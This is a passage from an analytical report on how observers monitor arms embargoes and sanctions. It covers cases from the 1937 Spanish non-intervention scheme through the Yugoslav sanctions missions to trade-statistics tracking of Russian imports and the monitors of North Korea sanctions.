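On 25 June 1937 a Liberal MP, Wilfrid Roberts, asked whether the observers had reported any war material entering Spain and whether the scheme had kept any out. Viscount Cranborne, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, replied that the Board had no reports of prohibited cargoes on ships that had submitted to observation, or over the land frontiers. He said it did have reports of a number of ships that had not followed the procedure, but had received satisfactory explanations in every case. According to Hansard, he said the Board's general impression was that the scheme "so far as it goes,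 is working effectively and well".

In the same answer, Cranborne said that arms were still reaching Spain through gaps in the scheme. The observers' count of zero therefore covered only the ships that had agreed to carry observers. The British government had published the rules, so anyone sending rifles could look up which flags required an observer and use a ship under a different flag.

There may have been zero reports because the observers made European-flagged ships too risky for smugglers. If Cocks was right about the *Amalienborg*, its owners thought changing its register was worth the trouble. But the observers may also have missed things, or hardly anyone shipping arms may have encountered them. The watched traffic was small. Between Huelva and Seville, normally a busy stretch, The Spectator counted at most three ships a day that a patrol could intercept.

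Historians disagree on the totals, but they generally estimate that Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union each sent several hundred aircraft over the whole war, along with tanks and guns, and that Italy also sent tens of thousands of troops. Much of this arrived before the observers started work or long after June 1937, so the totals can't be compared directly with ten weeks of reports, but they do show that the observers' reports missed a large trade.

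Testimony from people in Spain supports them. University of Nevada, Reno's *Non-Intervention Committee* quotes a contemporary who recalled arms pouring through Portuguese ports to Franco without customs inspection. The same person said deliveries later came openly through Cadiz, Vigo, Pasajes and Malaga. All four ports lay in British or French zones, so letting Germany and Italy patrol was not the only problem. A British captain off Cadiz had no more power over a Spanish-flagged ship than an Italian captain off Barcelona did.

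### The patrol breaks up

The naval patrol came closer than any other part of the scheme to causing a wider war. On 29 May Republican aircraft bombed the German warship *Deutschland* at Ibiza. Two days later German ships shelled the Republican port of Almería, and a British destroyer on patrol there had to move out of their line of fire. Germany and Italy stopped joining the patrol and the Committee's meetings until they had guarantees against further attacks.

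On 12 June the four naval powers agreed to ask both Spanish sides for assurances and to consult each other if anyone attacked a patrol ship. Germany and Italy returned to the patrol, but within a week Germany reported attacks on its cruiser *Leipzig* and demanded a joint demonstration by the four navies off Valencia, then the seat of the Republican government. Britain and France would not agree without an investigation. Germany withdrew from the patrol permanently on 23 June, and Italy did the same. Both still kept warships in Spanish waters, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Spanish War* (1937).

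Britain and France offered to patrol the whole coast themselves and to accept neutral observers on their warships. Germany and Italy replied that this would favour the Republic. On 2 July they proposed dropping the patrol, which they said had "utterly failed", but keeping the observers on ships and at land frontiers. They also wanted every government to recognise both Spanish sides as belligerents, which would have entitled the two Spanish navies to stop and search foreign ships for war goods.

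That proposal would have closed the gap in flag coverage, since a belligerent may search a Panamanian ship as well as a Danish one. It would also have helped Franco, who had the stronger navy, as a speaker in the Commons pointed out on 15 July (Hansard). As a compromise, Britain suggested placing international officers in Spanish ports instead of the patrol, and granting belligerent rights once foreign troops had left in substantial numbers. It also asked for supervision on the land frontiers, which had lapsed too, "to be restored at once". The talks stalled later in July when the Soviet Union refused to recognise Franco as a belligerent.

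With the diplomats deadlocked, the Committee decided on 6 August to ask the Board's chairman and secretary how to repair the scheme. Members had Van Dulm and Hemming's report by 26 August, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Observation Scheme* (1937). Their main recommendation, according to a press summary in Papers Past's *Not Effective*, was to end the patrol because it was costly and added little to the work of the observers on merchant ships. One British naval officer told The Spectator that the patrol seemed "rather a waste of effort and nerves", after ten-day stretches of steaming up and down the same ten miles of coast.

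The observers on merchant ships stayed. *Observers on Ships* (1937), in the Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, reported that on 21 September the Committee approved changes to make the scheme less of a nuisance to shipowners and to improve conditions for some of the staff. In March 1938 an MP asked the government how many munitions, aircraft and men had reached Franco from Germany and Italy since 1 February. The government replied that collecting such facts was really the job of the Board's "specially qualified officers" (Hansard, 1938), but those officers had no way to observe most of this traffic. The Committee disbanded in 1939, after Franco had won.

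### Farce or safety valve

That July, Cocks told the Commons that the whole plan was a farce. Headway (1937), the magazine of the League of Nations Union, a British peace organisation, wrote that the Committee fluctuated "between dull slumber and tragic farce". The Republic had a more serious complaint. It had never accepted a policy that denied a lawful government the right to buy arms. Its delegate, Julio Álvarez del Vayo, told the League that the control scheme had given Spaniards no proof of success.

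In late 1936 the British government defended non-intervention by arguing that it had confined the struggle to Spain (Hansard, 1936). The Spectator's *Non-Intervention* claimed that governments had kept the agreement far more often than they had broken it, and that it had eased tension "at the moment of the greatest peril". Sanchez (2000), in *Interests Eternal and Perpetual*, a study of British policy and the Royal Navy, largely accepts the government's argument. Sanchez considers non-intervention the best choice open to a weak Britain that wanted above all to avoid a general war, but also shortsighted.

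The war stayed in Spain, but it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed, since no major power seems to have wanted a general war over Spain in 1936 or 1937. The case for the observers is weaker than the case for the policy, because the government claimed success months before any observer boarded a ship. The naval patrol probably made things more dangerous for a time by keeping foreign warships close to a war in which some of their governments were taking sides. The observers on merchant ships caused no comparable crisis.

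A government that wanted to believe the pledge was working could also use the observers' clean reports to justify that belief. Cranborne gave the Commons both the Board's favourable impression and the gaps in a single answer, so listeners could take whichever half they preferred. An observer can reduce that risk by publishing the number of ships it did not see alongside the number of breaches it found. The patrolling navies could have supplied part of the first number by counting passing Spanish and Panamanian ships.

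### Customs officers around Yugoslavia

In the 1990s foreign observers again watched the routes into a country at war, this time alongside officials who could stop the goods. In May 1992 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory ban on almost all trade with the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) because of its part in the war in Bosnia. Neighbouring countries, already in economic upheaval, had to cut off some of their main trading routes and asked for help.

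The help came from Sanctions Assistance Missions, teams of foreign customs officers working in the neighbouring countries. Governments belonging to what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supplied the officers. The first three missions started in October 1992 in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and they eventually covered six countries, according to vLex. The European Commission ran a communications centre for them in Brussels. By March 1995 the centre had 26 staff, ten from the Commission and sixteen from nine governments, including the United States.

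The foreign officers advised the host country's customs service, which decided whether to let a lorry through and could seize its cargo. The Brussels centre linked the missions with the host governments, followed up suspected breaches and wrote evaluations for the UN sanctions committee. A border officer who doubted a lorry's papers could therefore have someone abroad check them. Nobody along the spectrometer's route to Moscow had used such a channel, and the observers in Seville could only report after the voyage.

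Other forces closed the water routes. From June 1993, customs and police officers patrolled the Danube in eight boats. In the Adriatic, ships from fourteen countries checked every vessel entering or leaving and sent any they had doubts about to Italian harbours, where the authorities inspected the cargo before releasing them. The patrol ships in the Adriatic were authorised to use force but never needed to. The British destroyers off Spain had also been allowed to stop ships, but only to read their papers.

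The people involved thought the operation had worked well. In June 1996 officials and experts from 29 countries met in Copenhagen to review it. Their report is in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 24 September 1996 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1996). They called the economic sanctions "remarkably effective" and thought they might have been the most important single reason why Belgrade accepted the Dayton peace agreement in November 1995. They attributed the sanctions' success mainly to international cooperation.

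The judgment of the meeting's two chairmen calls for some caution, because one coordinated the sanctions and the other directed the Brussels centre. They judged the sanctions by Belgrade's change of policy, which also had military causes, including NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. That change is evidence about pressure on a government, but it doesn't measure what share of the smuggling the customs officers caught.

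The Yugoslav ban was also easier to monitor than an arms ban. It covered nearly all goods except food and medical supplies, and later allowed other humanitarian goods with the UN committee's approval. An officer on the Hungarian border did not have to work out whether a machine tool was for a car factory or an arsenal, because it was banned either way. Someone monitoring a pledge on dual-use goods has to work that out for most shipments.

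A smaller mission was closer to the Spanish scheme because it depended on the consent of the government it was watching. In August 1994 Belgrade broke with the Bosnian Serbs and closed its border with them to everything except food, clothing and medicine. The next month it accepted international civilian observers, who worked alongside Yugoslav customs officers and could look into any vehicle they suspected, though Belgrade kept control of the crossings. On 23 September the Security Council suspended some of the sanctions on Yugoslavia, so Belgrade had something to gain from showing the observers that it was keeping its word.

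## Tracking shipments from outside through trade records and ship movements

The observers at Yugoslavia's border needed Belgrade's consent, and those on ships bound for Spain could board only because the ships' own governments had ordered the masters to take them. An observer without such access can still use records that other people keep. Customs services count goods to collect duty, carriers write waybills so that the right person gets the cargo, and ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. Nobody keeps these records to monitor a pledge, so each leaves out something the observer needs.

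### What each record shows and leaves out

Customs statistics cover the most trade. Most governments publish the value, and usually the weight, of the goods they traded with each partner under each six-digit customs code, and the UN collects the figures in its Comtrade database. An observer can look up the value of the processors Germany sold to Kazakhstan in a given month. The totals don't identify the buyer or seller, or separate controlled chips from ordinary ones. Complete data for a year also take at least another full year to arrive, according to Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier (2023) in *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations*, a manual for the International Monetary Fund.

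Some governments publish too little trade data. Russia stopped releasing product-level trade figures in 2022, so observers reconstruct its trade from what its partners report. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), for example, combines data from 38 countries that accounted for 80 per cent of Russia's trade. The United Arab Emirates reports no product-level figures. This is a serious gap because about 5 per cent of Russia's imports of the most sensitive goods came from there in 2023, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published by the KSE Institute in Kyiv. A government can also alter its totals, and *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) mentions concealing sanctioned trade as a possible motive.

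Goods that only pass through a country usually do not appear in its trade statistics. According to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026), transshipped goods either never enter the customs territory or enter it only temporarily, so statisticians exclude them. The spectrometer whose papers were changed in Istanbul is probably missing from Turkish figures for this reason.

Bills of lading are more detailed, because each one covers a single consignment. The US government releases data from the manifests of arriving ships, and companies resell it with records from some other countries. An observer can use these records to spot a new importer, see what it buys and find out when a shipment left port. But the American data leave out air cargo, and small, expensive electronics usually travel by air. Companies can also ask the government to withhold their names. Even a complete record may list only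 two forwarders, as the spectrometer's master waybill did.

A large ship on an international voyage must carry a transponder that broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed. Shore stations and satellites pick up the signals, and anyone can buy a ship's track. In 1937 the Non-Intervention Board had no reports on the *Marqués de Comillas* because the ship was Spanish. An observer today could check whether a ship of any flag had called at Cadiz, unless the crew had switched off the transponder or sent a false position.

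A ship's track is most informative when the ship carries a single cargo. A tanker that leaves an oil terminal low in the water is almost certainly carrying oil, and outside groups publish regular figures for Russia's exports by sea. Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Oil Tracker*, estimate that these exports rose 15 per cent in December 2025 from the previous month. Moiseienko (2026), in *Russia Sets Three Oil Export Records Via Baltic Ports in January 2026*, cites a monitoring group's count of 12.7 million tonnes of crude from Russia's Baltic ports that month. A container ship may carry thousands of boxes for thousands of customers, so its track doesn't show whether any of them holds chips. Satellite images, which *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) uses to measure sea trade, have the same limit.

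Company registers help an observer find out who is behind a name on a shipping record. They usually give the date of incorporation, the address and the directors, and sometimes the owners. The Wisconsin Project's *Red Flags in Real Cases* (2023) uses ten US enforcement cases to identify warning signs, including the customer's structure, the destination, the logistics and the alleged end use. A register search might have shown that the spectrometer's consignee in Moscow shared an address with the company that had arranged the purchase. An observer can also check names against official lists. The Council of the EU (2026) added 60 entities to one such list in April for supporting Russia's military industry, including some outside Russia.

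Owners can hide from a register, though. Sayari (2026), a company that sells ownership data and so has a commercial interest in the problem, describes how a Russian under sanctions could own a Turkish importer of semiconductors through three layers of Hong Kong companies. Each company would hold 30 to 40 per cent, and nominees would hold the rest. A search for the Turkish company would show nothing unusual.

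Markings on recovered equipment are the strongest evidence that goods arrived. An investigator can read the maker's name, part number and sometimes serial number on a component from a crashed drone, then ask the manufacturer which distributor bought it and the distributor who bought it next. Companies may refuse to answer. Many chips carry only a batch code, so the trace can end with a distributor who sold the batch to dozens of customers. The part may also have arrived before the embargo. Risinger and colleagues report that Russia's imports of the most sensitive circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile before the invasion of Ukraine. Battlefield recoveries also don't include the machine tools used to make the weapons.

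### Mirror statistics

When two countries both publish their figures, an observer can compare them. Mirror statistics set what country A says it exported to country B against what B says it imported from A:

gap = (B's reported imports from A − freight and insurance) − A's reported exports to B

The allowance for freight and insurance is necessary because customs services generally include those costs in the value of imports but not exports. If the gap is positive, B recorded more goods arriving than A recorded leaving, which can happen when a smuggler hides goods from A's customs service. If it is negative, goods that A recorded as leaving for B never appeared in B's figures. Geourjon and colleagues call a flow that only the exporting country recorded a "lost export", and one that only the importing country recorded an "orphan import". The spectrometer was presumably a lost export, because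 the American filing named a company in Uzbekistan but the instrument went to Moscow.

Most gaps between one country's export figures and its partner's import figures have innocent causes. The biggest is often re-exports, which are goods that a country imports and then sells abroad without much processing. Under international guidelines, statisticians should record imports by country of origin but exports by last known destination. When an American distributor sends Taiwanese chips to Mexico, the United States records an export to Mexico, while Mexico records an import from Taiwan. In an OECD example, the American and Mexican figures for US semiconductor shipments to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024. Only about 30 per cent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, so an observer often has to guess at the correction.

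The exporting and importing countries' records can also differ because of timing, particularly when goods sit in a customs warehouse for months. The two customs services may put the same article under different codes, convert currencies at different rates, use different minimum values for recording shipments, or withhold some trade as confidential. Customs officers also tend to check exports less carefully than imports, because they seldom collect duty on exports.

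In an invented example, country A reports exporting $50 million of processors to country B in a year, and B reports importing $42.4 million of them from A. An observer with more detailed data than most have might compare the two figures as follows.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| B's reported imports from A | 42.4 |
| Subtract freight and insurance, at 6 per cent of the goods' value | −2.4 |
| Add goods that left A in December and reached B in January | +2.0 |
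| Add goods made in a third country, which B recorded as coming from there | +4.0 |
| Add goods that B recorded under another code | +1.0 |
| B's adjusted imports | 47.0 |
| A's reported exports | 50.0 |
| Remaining gap | −3.0 |

After the freight allowance alone, the gap is −$10 million, and innocent causes explain $7 million of it. The remaining $3 million may be processors diverted on the way, stock in a free zone, or a clerk's mistake. It also depends on the freight assumption. Chips are light and valuable, so shipping might add only 1 per cent to their price, in which case the unexplained gap shrinks to about −$1 million.

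The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) uses a comparison by Canada's statistics office of Canadian and Chinese trade figures for 2016. Canada reported importing $48.6 billion of goods from China, while China reported exporting only $27.3 billion to Canada. Chinese goods that reached Canada through other countries, mostly the United States, accounted for $20.7 billion of the difference. After small corrections for timing and re-exports, only $0.5 billion remained.

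The results for single products were much more mixed. Re-exports explained nearly all of a $542 million difference between the two countries' figures for Canadian exports of light vehicles to China. For Chinese exports of video-game consoles to Canada, allowing for indirect trade widened the difference from $304 million to $590 million. China also recorded $213 million of durum wheat imports from Canada, while Canada recorded no such exports. When such differences remain, the UN Statistics Division advises statisticians to check the original customs declarations and, if necessary, contact the companies.

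An observer of a pledge usually can't do either, but still has to examine products one at a time, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when products are grouped into a broader category. Geourjon and colleagues say that only a formal customs check can establish fraud, so an outsider can use a gap only to choose which route to examine more closely, as analysts have done with servers moving between Malaysia and China.

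### Antiques, toys and a reason to lie

A single gap between recorded exports and imports proves little, but an observer can test whether gaps are wider where smuggling ought to be easier. *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (Fisman and Wei, 2009) did this for antiques more than a hundred years old. Most countries restrict their export, but the United States charges no duty on them and seldom treats them as contraband. A dealer therefore has a reason to hide an antique from Egyptian customs, for example, but declare it honestly in New York, where customs can seize it if the declaration is false.

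Fisman and Wei compared US import figures with the exports that 162 countries reported sending to the United States between 1996 and 2005, which gave them 1,193 pairs of annual figures. They measured each gap in logarithms, so that it reflected the proportion of trade missing from the exporter's records. They then compared the gaps with a World Bank index of how corrupt each country's officials seemed to be.

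More corrupt countries under-reported more, with a correlation of 0.52 in the figures for 2000. The pattern held after Fisman and Wei allowed for income and region, and it was stronger for countries with works among the highlights of the Metropolitan Museum in New York, their measure of how much there was to smuggle. Corrupt countries might just keep poor records, so Fisman and Wei ran the same test on toys, which also enter the United States duty-free but which nobody needs to smuggle out. The gap for toys was unrelated to corruption.

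An observer of dual-use goods could adapt the toy test by comparing a sensitive customs code with an ordinary one on the same route. The antiques result rests almost entirely on differences between countries, and the link was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Wei compared each country only with itself over time. They also warn that their figures cannot be used to estimate the total illicit trade, because recorded imports tend to exceed recorded exports for all goods.

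The method also needs one side of the trade to have no reason to lie. Fisman and Wei suggest trying it on potassium permanganate, a chemical with many lawful uses that drug producers also need, because some countries control it much more tightly than others. With dual-use goods bound for an embargoed country, both the buyer and the seller may have something to hide.

### Electronics reaching Russia

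The largest recent test of these methods began in 2022, when the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Unlike a voluntary pledge, these controls are legally binding, but researchers outside government have no more access to the shipments than observers of a pledge would.

The governments made the researchers' work easier by agreeing on a common high-priority list of 50 six-digit customs codes for the goods that Russian arms makers need most. The list has six tiers, from integrated circuits at the top to computer-controlled machine tools. Anyone can look up these codes in Comtrade, but not Wassenaar's technical thresholds. The codes are still broad, though, and they include 8542.31, which covers the A100.

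The newest figures are in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the second edition of the KSE Institute's report, published in July. Russia's imports under the 50 codes have been down by more than half in value for an extended period, even though its arms industry was expanding. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls have almost disappeared. China's share of these imports has risen from 25 to 30 per cent before the war to 75 to 85 per cent now.

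Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced Russia's old suppliers of processors and one other class of integrated circuit. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of the chips are still Western-designed or allied-made and now reach Russia by a longer route. Trade statistics cannot show whether this is true, because re-exports make up about 90 per cent of Hong Kong's exports, and its lawful purchases of these goods are so large that any share going on to Russia would not stand out.

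Prices are another clue. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for goods under the same codes. Some of the gap may reflect better or more specialised goods, since Russia was already paying more in 2021. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above world prices for most of the war. The figures suggest that Chinese sellers know Russia has few alternatives, but they don't show that the controls have made everything on the list expensive.

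Actual trade is probably higher than reported trade. Risinger and colleagues compared Comtrade with detailed Russian customs records, which were available through unofficial channels until 2023, and found that Russia's trading partners had under-reported by much more than freight costs could explain. China and Hong Kong appeared to be two important sources of the difference. Partners also have a growing reason to conceal sales. India's exports to Russia in one tier of electronics rose from at most $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September, after a reported American warning to Indian banks. An observer with only the monthly totals can't tell how much of the trade stopped and how much moved to a route with worse records.

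Exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus also jumped. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* finds the increase too large for local demand, though it concedes that the evidence is circumstantial. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, found stronger evidence in mirror statistics, which compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's. A lorry from Germany to Kazakhstan can lawfully drive through Russia, and if it unloads in Russia, German customs has recorded an export that Kazakhstan never records as an import.

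The three economists looked at exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia. They compared these with exports to the rest of the world, before and after the sanctions, for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. About half of the abnormal exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023 were never recorded as imports there. The missing share was larger for sanctioned goods, though the two groups of goods had followed the same trend before March 2022. Poor Kazakh record-keeping would not explain why the losses began with the sanctions and were larger for sanctioned goods.

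Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra sanctioned exports to the three countries, including the missing goods, replaced only about 10 per cent of what the EU and Britain had stopped selling directly to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock likewise find little evidence that suppliers rerouted high-priority goods through the customs union on a large scale, with network equipment as the main exception.

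Rising sales to Russia from third countries aren't always evasion, because a Chinese factory may be selling its own bearings to a customer that a German supplier has dropped. In *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) tried to distinguish evasion from ordinary trade by comparing Russia-friendly countries with neutral ones, since both remained free to trade with Russia. After the invasion, the chance that a friendly country exported a given high-priority product to Russia rose by 20 percentage points more than it did for neutral countries. The chance that a sanctioning country exported such a product to a friendly country also rose, by 4 percentage points more than for neutral destinations.

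The two increases are consistent with goods moving from the West through friendly countries to Russia. But the test measures only whether any trade took place, not how much, and friendly countries might also have been quicker to sell Russia their own products. Re-export records would be better evidence, but among the friendly countries only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan supplied them. In those three, the chance of re-exporting high-priority goods to Russia rose by nearly 8 percentage points more than in neutral countries.

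### What investors may know

DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, used share prices instead of trade records. They reasoned that some investors know when an arms maker is breaking an embargo, even if the public does not. If fighting suddenly gets worse in an embargoed country, a company that obeys the embargo should lose value because legal sales now look further off, while a company that sells there illegally should gain because demand has risen.

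They identified 18 sudden events that had made a war worse or calmer in eight countries that were under UN arms embargoes at some point between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia and Yugoslavia. For 153 publicly traded arms makers, they calculated how much each share price moved over the three days around an event, beyond what the overall stock market's movement would predict.

When a conflict worsened in a country under an embargo, shares in companies based in less corrupt countries fell by about 0.4 per cent on average, while shares in those based in more corrupt countries rose by about 0.7 per cent. Prices generally moved the opposite way when a conflict eased. Similar events in countries not under an embargo produced no such difference between the two groups. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the test on 396 other dates before and after the events, only one gave as large a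 difference.

The result is an average, and it depends on investors being well informed, which nobody can check directly. It also doesn't distinguish companies that sold to the embargoed country from those that sold to a middleman. The two economists also looked for individual suspects and found 23 suspicious chains of price movements at 19 companies. They offer these as a way to choose targets for investigation, not as proof. Some chains could have arisen by chance, because the search covered up to 2,754 pairs of companies and events.

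The method would probably work less well for dual-use goods. The price effects were stronger for small arms makers, presumably because embargoed sales made up more of their business. A large electronics manufacturer earns so much from lawful sales that a diverted batch would hardly affect its share price, and the small distributor that diverted it is unlikely to be publicly traded.

### False alarms and a second source

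All these methods produce suspicions, and most of those suspicions will be wrong if diversion is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 shipments were diversions. If the test caught 80 of them instead of 90 and still wrongly flagged 495 lawful shipments, only 80 of its 575 alerts, about 14 per cent, would be right.

The observer doesn't know the true rate of diversion either. If it were 3 per cent, a third of the alerts would be right. Official records are a poor guide to the rate. Customs officers in Gabon found errors in only 1.13 per cent of the declarations they checked between 2013 and 2015, and Geourjon and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were missing fraud or not reporting it.

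If the observer checks the 575 flagged shipments against a second source that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the second check confirms 64 of the 80 diversions and wrongly confirms about 25 of the 495 lawful shipments. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 14 to about 72 per cent, but the observer misses 36 diversions instead of 20.

That improvement depends on the two sources being independent. Trade statistics and a leaked customs database both come from the same declarations, so a clerk's error appears in both. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 lawful shipments would still be flagged along with the 64 diversions, and only about a fifth of the alerts would be correct. It's better to combine records that different people made for different reasons. A mirror gap and the founding date of the importing company,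 for example, are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

A marked component from a recovered weapon is an especially good second source because it shows that the part did not stay in ordinary use, such as in an office in Almaty. If the maker can trace the part to one sale after the controls began, a false alarm is very unlikely. But investigators recover few components and can trace fewer still, so most of the 575 alerts would stay unresolved.

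## What an observer's findings can do without penalties

An observer who confirms a diversion still needs others to act on it. The observer can raise the matter privately with the government concerned, or publish it. Prosecutors, licensing offices, banks, insurers and ship registers can then use the finding, and other governments can stop cooperating with the offender. The Non-Intervention Committee of the 1930s left nearly all action on violations to the offender's own government.

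Two bodies without enforcement powers have monitored the UN sanctions on North Korea, first one inside the UN and then one outside it. The UN lists ten Security Council resolutions, from 2006 to 2017, as the basis for the first body's mandate. Among other things, they ban arms trade with North Korea and forbid other countries to let North Koreans earn money on their soil. The resolutions bind every UN member, so a government that ignores a finding may be breaking international law, and its prosecutors may already have an offence to charge. Observers of a voluntary pledge can't count on international or criminal law to back their findings. SIPRI found that Russia openly violated the arms embargo on North Korea in 2024, even though the embargo was binding.

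### Two monitors of the same sanctions

The UN Panel of Experts started work in 2009. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members, who reported to the Security Council's sanctions committee on North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The committee, known as the 1718 Committee, can add names to the UN sanctions list if all 15 members agree. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, while the panel was looking into Russian purchases of North Korean weapons. Russia and China had wanted a clause ending the sanctions themselves within a year, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024).

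That October eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in MSMT's *Joint Statement on Establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Security Council resolution, renewed yearly until April 2024 | Joint statement by its members |
| Membership | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United States |
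| Main sources | Governments, UN bodies, its own inquiries and visits | Members' own information, civil-society groups, public sources |
| Reports | 20 between 2010 and 2024 | Three: May 2025, October 2025, September 2026 |

Neither body could force anyone to hand over a document, but the panel could at least ask in the Security Council's name. Nobody is obliged to help a body outside the UN, as a former coordinator of the panel points out in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024).

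MSMT therefore depends on its members, and outsiders often can't check what they supply. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites an unnamed member government's estimate that North Korea shipped as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds to Russia in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group working from public data, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The counts may cover different ammunition, but readers can't reconcile them because the government did not publish its method. The MSMT report has better evidence on missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, documented missile wreckage in Ukraine with Korean lettering inside and parts marked "113", possibly the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

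### Private questions and publication

Asking in private gives an honest government time to investigate and a mistaken observer a chance to learn of the mistake. It achieves little when the recipient wants the trade to continue. The panel always offered a right of reply, but its former coordinator wrote that neither the evaders nor the governments helping them ever gave a useful answer in the two years before the coordinator left in April 2023.

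MSMT has kept the practice. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it privately warned 35 countries that North Koreans were working there. It printed only the replies that contained new information or described action. Laos had answered an earlier inquiry in July. According to Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, its government said that 19 of the North Koreans MSMT had identified arrived in 2018 and 2019 and had all left by 2025. It also denied that several companies on MSMT's list existed. MSMT could hardly have found the departure dates by itself, but it has no right to check them against border records.

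Publication sometimes works where a private request has failed. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, gives an example in 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024). Several North Korean banks under UN sanctions were still connected to SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages. The panel spent a long time asking SWIFT to disconnect them, without success, so Kleine-Ahlbrandt described the case in the panel's 2017 report. After heavy press coverage, SWIFT cut the banks off, and Belgium withdrew its permission for SWIFT to take fees from them. This account comes from the person who wrote up the case, but the sequence is persuasive because SWIFT had already refused the panel's private requests.

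The panel's 2019 report also criticised delays in approving aid shipments to North Korea, for which Kleine-Ahlbrandt blames the United States. The 1718 Committee then sped up its approvals. In both cases the people who had to change were in institutions that cared about their standing with the report's readers, but North Korea's government doesn't. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) cites the State Department as saying that North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after MSMT's October 2025 report on its cyber operations.

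Once a finding is public, the observer also can't control how people repeat it. MSMT estimated in September 2026 that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) puts the figure at around 100,000, close to the top of that range. Greig gives about the same number and wrongly calls the earlier MSMT report a UN document.

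### Prosecutors, licensing offices and sanctions lists

In 2017 NK Pro, a sister publication of the specialist site NK News, reported that linked companies in Singapore were exporting drink, watches and perfume for North Korea's luxury shops. The panel investigated two of the companies and recommended UN sanctions on two affiliates, according to NK News' *Singaporean companies investigated for N. Korea luxury goods, financial sanctions*. NK News' *Singaporean at heart of NK Pro investigation charged with sanctions violations* (2018) reported that Singapore then charged their director on 161 counts. South China Morning Post's *Singapore man gets 34 months in jail for exporting luxury goods* reported that the director was sentenced to 34 months in prison and the company was fined $645,412, over goods worth $4.4 million.

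The panel's report may not have caused the prosecution, since journalists had published before the panel did and the police may have had other leads. For a pledge, the law Singapore used matters more than what prompted the case. Singapore made regulations in 2010 to carry out the UN sanctions, and a North Korean who had helped with the sales was convicted under them, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man Convicted For Supplying Designated Luxury Items* (2020). Without such regulations, the prosecutors would have had only the charges that the director had conspired to defraud banks.

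MSMT's October 2025 report, which covered North Koreans who use stolen or purchased identities to get remote technology jobs, prompted some action by countries outside its membership. According to Greig, Argentina opened an investigation into a suspected money launderer and froze assets, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned people and companies in Vietnam and Laos that MSMT had identified. Australia, the EU and the United States imposed more sanctions that October, which build on MSMT's reporting, according to a joint statement in News' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026). The EU's decision covered three people and four entities, and ten European countries outside the EU aligned themselves with it, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU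 nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

The steps by Argentina and Pakistan are better evidence of MSMT's influence than the American sanctions. The United States supplies MSMT with information, so it may have been ready to sanction those companies anyway.

Licensing offices also use reports, though less publicly. RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, by Aaron Arnold, the panel's finance expert from 2019 to 2021, says the panel's cases helped governments, especially those with little money for the work, write their own rules and understand vague obligations. But a licensing officer can refuse only buyers who apply, and a buyer named in a report can apply under another name.

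### Banks, insurers and ship registers

Companies often acted on the findings faster than governments did. The former coordinator recalls that banks, insurers and due-diligence departments took up every detail the panel published, including account numbers and ships' names, while at UN level "literally nothing" happened. A bank can close an account on suspicion, without a trial or a vote. These decisions are mostly invisible, and nobody announces how many accounts were closed because of a report, or how many belonged to lawful customers dropped by mistake.

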